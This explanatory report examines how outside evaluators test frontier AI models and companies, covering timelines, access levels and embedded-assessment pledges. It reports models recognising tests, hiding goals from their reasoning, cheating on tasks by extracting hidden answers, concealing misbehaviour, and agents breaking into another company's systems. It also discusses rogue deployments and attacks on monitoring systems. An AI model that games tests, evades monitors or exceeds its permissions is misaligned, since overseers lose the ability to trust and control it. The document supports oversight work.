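- The model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing the goal down, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so.
- The model might recognise a safety test and behave better during it, without any sign of this in its written reasoning.
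- For some of the nine routes, Anthropic hadn't explained how it had judged the difficulty of the sabotage. Corrupting training data might be easy if the company took few precautions.

The exchange also led Anthropic to revise its report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An evaluator who only tested the model from outside would have had trouble discovering this.

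The second case, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of the four claims in Anthropic's argument: that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (ones that conflict with what the developer intends) from the company's assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't tested the two models in exactly the same way.

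METR doubted a main claim but still accepted the conclusion, partly because the other claims were still evidence against the risk. But here too METR relied partly on the model's uneventful weeks in public use, and said it would have been less confident without them. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence at the time was good enough.

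It also does not show that the model was safe in other respects. Anthropic's first sabotage report explicitly excluded politically biased content and help for novices who want to make biological weapons. METR did question some of Anthropic's framing. For example, it said Anthropic should state openly that its argument about Opus 4.6 depends on the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances to do damage.

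### Building a case from nothing

METR itself chose the question for its Frontier Risk Report. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

METR organised the evidence under means (what harm the agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). It combined its own tests of the companies' internal models with what the companies told it about how they used and monitored AI. METR tied the exercise to a period of time rather than a product launch, so it also covered models that the companies might never sell.

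METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

This finding might alarm someone who had just read that Opus 4.6 posed a "very low" sabotage risk. The two findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that staff could easily stop is far less serious than a catastrophe. They leave very different impressions because Anthropic had asked whether its model was likely to contribute to a disaster, while METR asked how far a group of agents could get.

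Building a case takes more work than reviewing one, and the evaluator has to defend its own choice of threats. The evaluator also still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the developers, and METR says this affected some of its choices. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little bearing on its conclusions. A customer or lawmaker who wants to know which company is most careful therefore needs another source, such as the Future of Life Institute's ratings, which draw on much less inside information.

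### Who examines bias, energy use and working conditions

Many of the harms that most concern the public fall outside both the sabotage reports and METR's investigation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) provides the most thorough count of who studies these harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders.

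They looked for seven subjects in these documents: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report's detail on each subject from 0 to 3, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

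Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77, while outsiders' averaged 2.64. Reports that companies published when they released a model averaged 0.56. Among the larger companies, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored zero on both environmental costs and working conditions.

The gap between developers and outsiders probably looks larger than it is. Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside sources by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was typically included because it evaluated bias. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a flawed test could get full marks if the report described it in detail. But even without the comparison, the developers' low scores show that companies publish little about these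 subjects.

The study can't show whether outsiders also do better on catastrophic risks. It excluded joint work with METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research because that work concerned other subjects, such as biological weapons.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One, from a company, said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, but they fit the trend in developers' reporting on environmental costs, which fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported these costs before, so lack of a method can't explain the fall.

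Working conditions are the most neglected subject. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned them, and outsiders hardly covered them either. An academic can test a public chatbot for racial bias, but such tests can't show how much a company pays its content moderators.

### Whether developers set the agenda

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the focus on catastrophic risk has let developers decide what evaluation is for. Their example is a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. Under the draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of people would probably not meet that standard.

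If this is right, changing who pays evaluators would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator with public funding and complete editorial freedom could still spend all its time on questions developers chose. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest this could happen without anyone giving orders, because evaluators and developers' staff in such a small field tend to share ideas about which AI risks matter and so may overlook the same things.

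The authors have a stake in the outcome. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, and two of them run an initiative to test AI in real-world conditions, the kind of work they want IVOs to do more of. They want evaluators to keep covering catastrophic risks and to cover everyday harms as well.

Some lawmakers, like developers, concentrate on catastrophic risks. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require audits of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments, and a bill in Congress has the same focus. By contrast, a pilot scheme in Connecticut will assess AI systems against whatever harms the state chooses.

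Independent researchers have also put frontier models first. California's governor asked three scholars to lead a study of AI policy, and Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on frontier models because they understood that this was what the governor wanted. They left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres, and many kinds of misuse, but called these important subjects for other work. Anka Reuel, who co-led the study of social impacts, also contributed, and she is unlikely to have ignored everyday harms on a developer's instructions.

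This weakens the charge but does not disprove it. Developers lobby legislators, as Anthropic did with its draft bill, and that lobbying may partly explain why some lawmakers share the companies' priorities. There is strong evidence that developers give social impacts too little attention, but much weaker evidence that they caused the wider focus on catastrophe.

Another defence of that focus is that the gravest risks may be visible only inside the companies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model, Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders can't test a model they can't use, so it makes sense for the few evaluators with inside access to look for dangers that outsiders would miss.

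If evaluators should use inside access to examine what outsiders can't see, they should also ask about some everyday harms. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can reliably report where their training data came from, how they treat moderation workers, and what their infrastructure consumes.

### One model under two questions

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and a recruitment firm plans to use it to screen job applicants. The developer commissions an evaluator to find out whether the model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which is a threshold in its safety framework. The evaluator would need:

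- the unreleased model, with the best tools and settings available, so that the tests show what it can do at its best
- long research tasks, along with the results that human researchers achieve on them
- records of how the developer's staff use the model and how often they have to correct it
- details of the model's training, and evidence of whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test
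- a description of the safeguards that would limit the model inside the company

A regulator asks another evaluator whether the screening tool unfairly rejects qualified people. This evaluator would need:

- the exact version of the model, and the instructions and settings that the recruitment firm gives it
- a large set of real applications, with a separate judgement of which applicants were qualified
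- the tool's pass rates for qualified applicants of different sexes, races and ages, and for those with disabilities
- records of how often recruiters overrule the tool
- complaints and appeals from rejected applicants
- the results of the firm's previous hiring process, for comparison

Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply, and the tool passes 600 of the men but only 480 of the women. The first evaluator could correctly report that the model is well below the research threshold, but their evidence would not show that 120 more women would have passed at the men's rate. The second evaluator would find this disparity but would not learn whether the model could speed up AI research.

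The two evaluators also need help from different organisations. The developer holds nearly everything on the first list, while the recruitment firm holds most of what is on the second, if anyone has collected it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that organisations often don't record what happens when people use AI.

If another customer used the same model to draft emails, the first evaluator's findings would still apply, because they concern the model itself. The findings about hiring wouldn't apply, and Kalkar and colleagues doubt that an email tool would need its own independent evaluation.

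## When testing happens and how far ahead it looks

A well-chosen question can still get a poor answer if the timing is wrong. Timing here means three things: how long evaluators have, when in a model's life they test it, and how long they expect their conclusion to hold. "Outside experts tested the model for two weeks before release" covers the first two but not the third. More testing time would not fill that gap, because even a conclusion based on months of work can go out of date when the developer changes the model.

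### How long evaluators have

Developers often thank outside testers without disclosing how much time the testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing durations that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. The entries for Opus 4.6 do match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The table combines entries from this list with two later evaluations by METR.

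| Model | Evaluator | Documented timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before release |
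| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release, length undisclosed |
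| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Before release, length undisclosed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | Before release, with a summary on 22 September |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, recommends a similar period for substantially new systems. GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose evaluator is known to have had access that early. The disclosed cases may not be typical, and evaluators may spend part of the time setting up their tests.

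Some companies report giving testers longer access. In the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its longest continuous access for an outside tester was between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Neither company names its testers, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time. Work inside a company can last even longer, as when Apollo Research spent four months at OpenAI.

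### What a short window rules out

UK AISI has described how much testing fits into a given period. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* divides its pilot approach into three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. They cover many areas, but give low confidence that the evaluator has seen the most the model can do.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff tailor their methods to the model and develop new attacks on its safeguards.
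- The deepest tests can take several weeks. They may include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.

A worrying result in one tier of testing is supposed to trigger the next tier. If an automated test turns up something strange on the fourth day, an evaluator with a one-week window has three days left for work that should take two weeks.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, and asked readers not to treat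 its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in a list of testers could easily have assumed that it had approved the model.

UK AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days and got a different result. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. This may be because the two teams used different scenarios. With more time, each could have run the other's to find out. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than its predecessors. It may therefore recognise many tests without mentioning them.

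A short testing window also makes it hard to find the instructions, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard software. An outside tester with only a few days could easily have found only the lower score.

Anthropic didn't have time to run its slowest biology tests on the final model, so it ran them on an earlier version and used automated tests to check that the two versions had comparable abilities. In one trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help. They scored an average of 0.50 with Opus 4 in two days, 0.61 with Opus 4.5 in four days and 0.52 with Opus 4.6 in three days, so the scores rose with the time allowed. Anthropic acknowledges that the time limits may explain some of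 the difference, so the trial is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a surprise that more runs of the same tests might not have resolved. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. As METR (2026) reported, the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

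| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but it had to rely on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR attributed the unreliable figures to the model's cheating, not to the testing schedule. But the obvious remedy, a new set of long tasks on which the model can't cheat, takes time to build.

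Developers work under time pressure too. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the model itself and to analyse the results. It judged the risk small, but warned that staff in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand.

### Danger before release

Most of the tests in the table took place shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is too late for some of the most serious dangers. Testing cars and toys just before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model could harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

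Switching a model off ends the other two dangers but not theft, because a thief can still take the stored weights and run them elsewhere. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it and avoid training models that their safeguards couldn't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It compares this with the precautions that people working with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology must take long before they have a product.

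METR considers testing before release probably necessary to prevent harms such as cybercrime by customers, but it objects to treating an unreleased model as safe.

The risk of deploying a model internally before outside tests finish depends on what the model can do and how many employees use it in the meantime. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended only after it had deployed the model widely within the company. xAI said that outside tests of Grok 4 ended before it deployed the model widely to its own staff. METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's timing probably did no harm. With a more dangerous model, the same timing would have exposed the company to the risk before outsiders could warn it.

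Evaluators also have reasons to test a model again after release. UK AISI points out that a developer can make an old model more capable by connecting it to web search or other software, and that outsiders may discover better ways to use it. A launch-day test result can therefore come to understate the model's capabilities even if its weights haven't changed. Such testing doesn't require the developer's invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no involvement from either.

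### Assessing a company at intervals

An evaluator can also examine everything the company does during a chosen period. METR has done this twice, in February and March 2026 for its Frontier Risk Report and again from August to October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that, in the second period, METR studied internal data from Anthropic for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees.

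METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. A test of one model at launch can't answer this, because it measures how capable the model is, not how fast capabilities are changing. Launch tests of successive models could show a trend, but only among released models. Anthropic had estimated in its Haiku 5.5 system card that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed its higher figure to including models Anthropic had not yet released. The ranges are too wide for the difference between 1.7 and 2 to mean much by itself, but it does show how evidence tied to launches can lag behind progress inside a company.

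Periodic assessment also covers models that never reach the market, as the Frontier Risk Report did. A delay in the evaluator's work doesn't hold up a product's release.

A company may train and release a dangerous model between periodic assessments. Illinois will require yearly audits, and a bill in Congress proposes assessments every six months. A developer that released a major model every eight weeks could release about three between six-monthly assessments. Evaluators would still need to test those models individually, at least the ones much more capable than their predecessors.

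### How long a conclusion lasts

Kalkar and colleagues would apply a finding only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and would require a review whenever the developer updates the model. This would prevent a company from citing an old test to support a new product. Applied literally, the rule would also require a lot of repeated work for minor updates.

METR has sometimes drawn conclusions about future models too. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. Three months later it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, according to its report, checked whether the model's design, training or access to tools had changed in ways that mattered for these risks. It found no such change and judged the new model a low-risk improvement.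 The earlier conclusion was useful because METR could check whether its conditions still held. Readers can't make a comparable check when a developer simply calls its next model "similar".

Forecasts about a whole company are harder to support. In its review of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it said that it lacked confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the work, Infobae reported.

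In other cases, the meaning of a result may change over time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. But METR said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A launch test can't show whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour unless the testers have deep access to the company's internal systems.

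### Harms that take months to appear

Some harms are too rare for a launch test to catch. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries, and Anthropic acknowledged that an audit of this size was certain to miss some very rare failures. A failure that happens once in every million queries would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the audit, if the audit's queries resembled ordinary use. If customers sent 10 million queries a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day.

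Other harms build up through replies that look harmless one at a time. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might gradually see less of their friends, even though an evaluator reading any one conversation would find only friendly advice. To detect this, researchers would have to measure people's social lives before they started using the chatbot, follow them for months, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. They can't finish such a study before release unless the developer runs a long trial with real users.

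Incident records are the other main source of evidence. A useful record includes what happened, which version of the model was involved, and how the customer had set it up. Researchers also need to know how much people used the model, because 50 complaints from 1,000 users is a much higher rate than 50 from 10 million. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment and to draw on both incidents and everyday use.

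OpenAI gets some of this evidence before release by having the new model respond in real conversations that users had with an older one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. These replayed conversations are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than invented trick questions. They can't show how people would change after months with the new model, because the users were talking to the old one.

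### The cost of waiting

Developers can reply that long tests do not suit products that are replaced so quickly. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and the *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5, on 24 July, about eight weeks later. A test of 20 business days would take up half of that time. If it delayed the release, the company would lose sales and customers would wait longer for a better product.

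The delay could also make customers less safe. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. If this is correct, each extra week of testing would have left people using a riskier model. The argument doesn't work for a new model with dangerous abilities that the old one lacked, and nobody can be sure whether a new model has such abilities without testing it.

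Developers can also point out that slow findings may arrive too late to matter. METR published its review of Anthropic's February case on automated research on 8 May 2026. The review covered Opus 4.6, which had been released three months earlier. Less than three weeks after the review was published, Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.8.

This reply is convincing for a fault that exists in only one model, but many faults persist after the developer replaces the model. In Anthropic's pilot tests, Opus 4.6 resisted misuse less well when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, and Opus 4.5 had much the same weakness. A late report on Opus 4.5 would therefore still have been useful to people using its replacement. Findings about a company's safeguards can stay useful even longer. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents,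 and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, which could matter for every model those systems monitor. And if a developer lets people download a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies when it releases a successor.

Longer testing doesn't always require a later release. Evaluators can start on early versions, as METR did with GPT-5, and use the last days to check whether their results hold for the final version. They can also save the longest tests for models that differ greatly from earlier ones. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one week less than on GPT-5, and built on what it had learned about the earlier model.

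## What evaluators are allowed to see

The developer usually has the best evidence about its own safety claims. It knows what it trained a model on, how earlier versions behaved, and what its AI agents have been doing for its staff. Outsiders can see this information only with the developer's permission, so the evaluators with the most access also depend most on the developer's goodwill. Evaluators who test the public product don't need permission, but they can check far fewer claims.

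Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When developers give evaluators more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each one, and the public rarely sees the terms.

### Five levels of access

An evaluator may get up to five levels of access, from shallowest to deepest: the public product, a model without its safeguards, the model's reasoning text, its training data and earlier versions, and the company's internal records and staff.

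Evaluators need only the public product to check claims about what customers can get. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to write phishing emails, anyone with an account can test the claim by asking for one. But a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if the safeguard failed. Suppose a tester asks 100 virology questions, and the model refuses 70 and answers 27 of the other 30 correctly. Without the safeguard, it might answer anywhere from 27 to 97 of the 100 correctly.

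Testing a version without safeguards resolves most of that uncertainty. If it answers 85 questions correctly, the tester has a much better estimate of what a thief could do with the stolen model. The tester still needs the ordinary version to find out whether the safeguards work.

Reasoning text helps evaluators judge why a model acted as it did. An AI agent that overwrites a colleague's file may have made a mistake or been hiding something, and the action looks the same either way. The model's chain of thought may show which it was, although a model can have a motive it never writes down. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR received raw chains of thought from the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

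Evaluators need training data and checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, to assess claims about training. A finished model may behave badly without showing when or why the behaviour started. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI that, as this training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. Researchers have to compare checkpoints to see a trend like this.

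Evaluators need access to internal records and staff to check claims about the company itself. For example, if a developer says that it monitors all the agents its employees use, no test of a model can confirm this. An evaluator would have to compare the list of running agents with the monitoring logs, then find out what staff did when the monitor raised an alarm. Interviews can also reveal problems that the evaluator didn't know to look for.

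An evaluator can read internal documents without ever touching a model, so these levels don't always build on one another. Jacob Charnock and colleagues combine different kinds of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Their Access Level 1 is the minimum they consider appropriate for frontier models under the EU's code of practice. They think it may suit minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk. Even at this level, the developer tells evaluators about its internal test runs, including any conflicting results and dangerous tendencies, but the evaluators have to take its word for much of this.

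Charnock and colleagues read the code as suggesting that developers probably need to provide the model's checkpoints, variants and chain of thought for a full risk assessment. A developer could dispute this interpretation. AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) and information about known vulnerabilities.

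Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to trust the developer. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors use more non-public information and look at the company more broadly. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. They wrote in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so even an auditor with very generous access would have to trust the company to some extent.

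Developers object that deep access could expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A developer could, for example, show its most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This answers much of the concern about leaks, but a developer could still refuse the arrangement.

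### The September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

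On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic said such access would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

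Researchers soon tried to define what the pledges should mean in practice. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by a research organisation that studies AI governance, argued that embedding could improve security as well as access. It recommended that assessments cover at least three things:

- how the developer monitors its internal agents
- what those agents have permission to do, and which security controls limit them
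- whether the models' goals and behaviour match what the developer intends

GovAI wanted the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

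### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access, which also determine what an evaluator can publish:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
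| Third | Roughly what an employee would have | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six-person team can use Anthropic's internal systems roughly as the company's own risk assessors do. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This could matter as much as the technical access, because employees who had to ask permission before each conversation would probably talk to the team less often.

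METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged communications, or model architecture (the design of the model's neural network). Each exclusion is understandable but limits what METR can evaluate. Without customer data, METR will have more trouble checking claims about how people misuse Claude. Legal privilege could cover parts of Anthropic's discussions after an incident, because its lawyers are likely to be involved. Architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in its written chain of thought, which many safety arguments depend on. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak its designs, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

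The embedded team also works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps the six from showing a puzzling result to most of the colleagues best qualified to explain it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic, is also at an early stage. Anthropic says it starts newer partners on narrower terms because it needs to know whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is reasonable for a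 first project, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when an evaluator has earned the right to publish without its approval.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said that, depending on the assessment, they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Each assessor has a different task:

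| Assessor | Question | Main access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Checkpoints, recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run |
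| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected tests and their results, transcripts, and a handful of models with raw chains of thought |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | Internal models and systems |

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes information. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI build safer models, but by the Frontier Model Forum's distinction, its work would supplement OpenAI's own more than check OpenAI's claims.

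The assessors' payment arrangements also differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and office space. METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments, while Apollo usually does.

Apollo has the longest pilot with a stated length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

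1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
2. Strong tests don't cause the models to attempt it.
3. The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Investigating the first claim requires evidence from training, and investigating the third requires records of how OpenAI uses its models. A final model might be enough to investigate the second. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three subjects.

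Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo can therefore tell readers that its access was limited, but it may not know what it would have found with full access.

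The rules on staff interviews are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If someone not on the list approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish information from any employee conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a gap in the monitoring logs. If OpenAI declined and Apollo couldn't get the logs, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and a public report shouldn't rest on rumour, but it works badly for problems that left no written record.

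Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the participating Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that process isn't enough, it can go directly to the committee.

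Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Access to unreleased models is a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators, but Transluce can publish results only about released ones. The committee will receive the complete findings.

### Whether the agreements match the promises

OpenAI's agreements don't provide the access that Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

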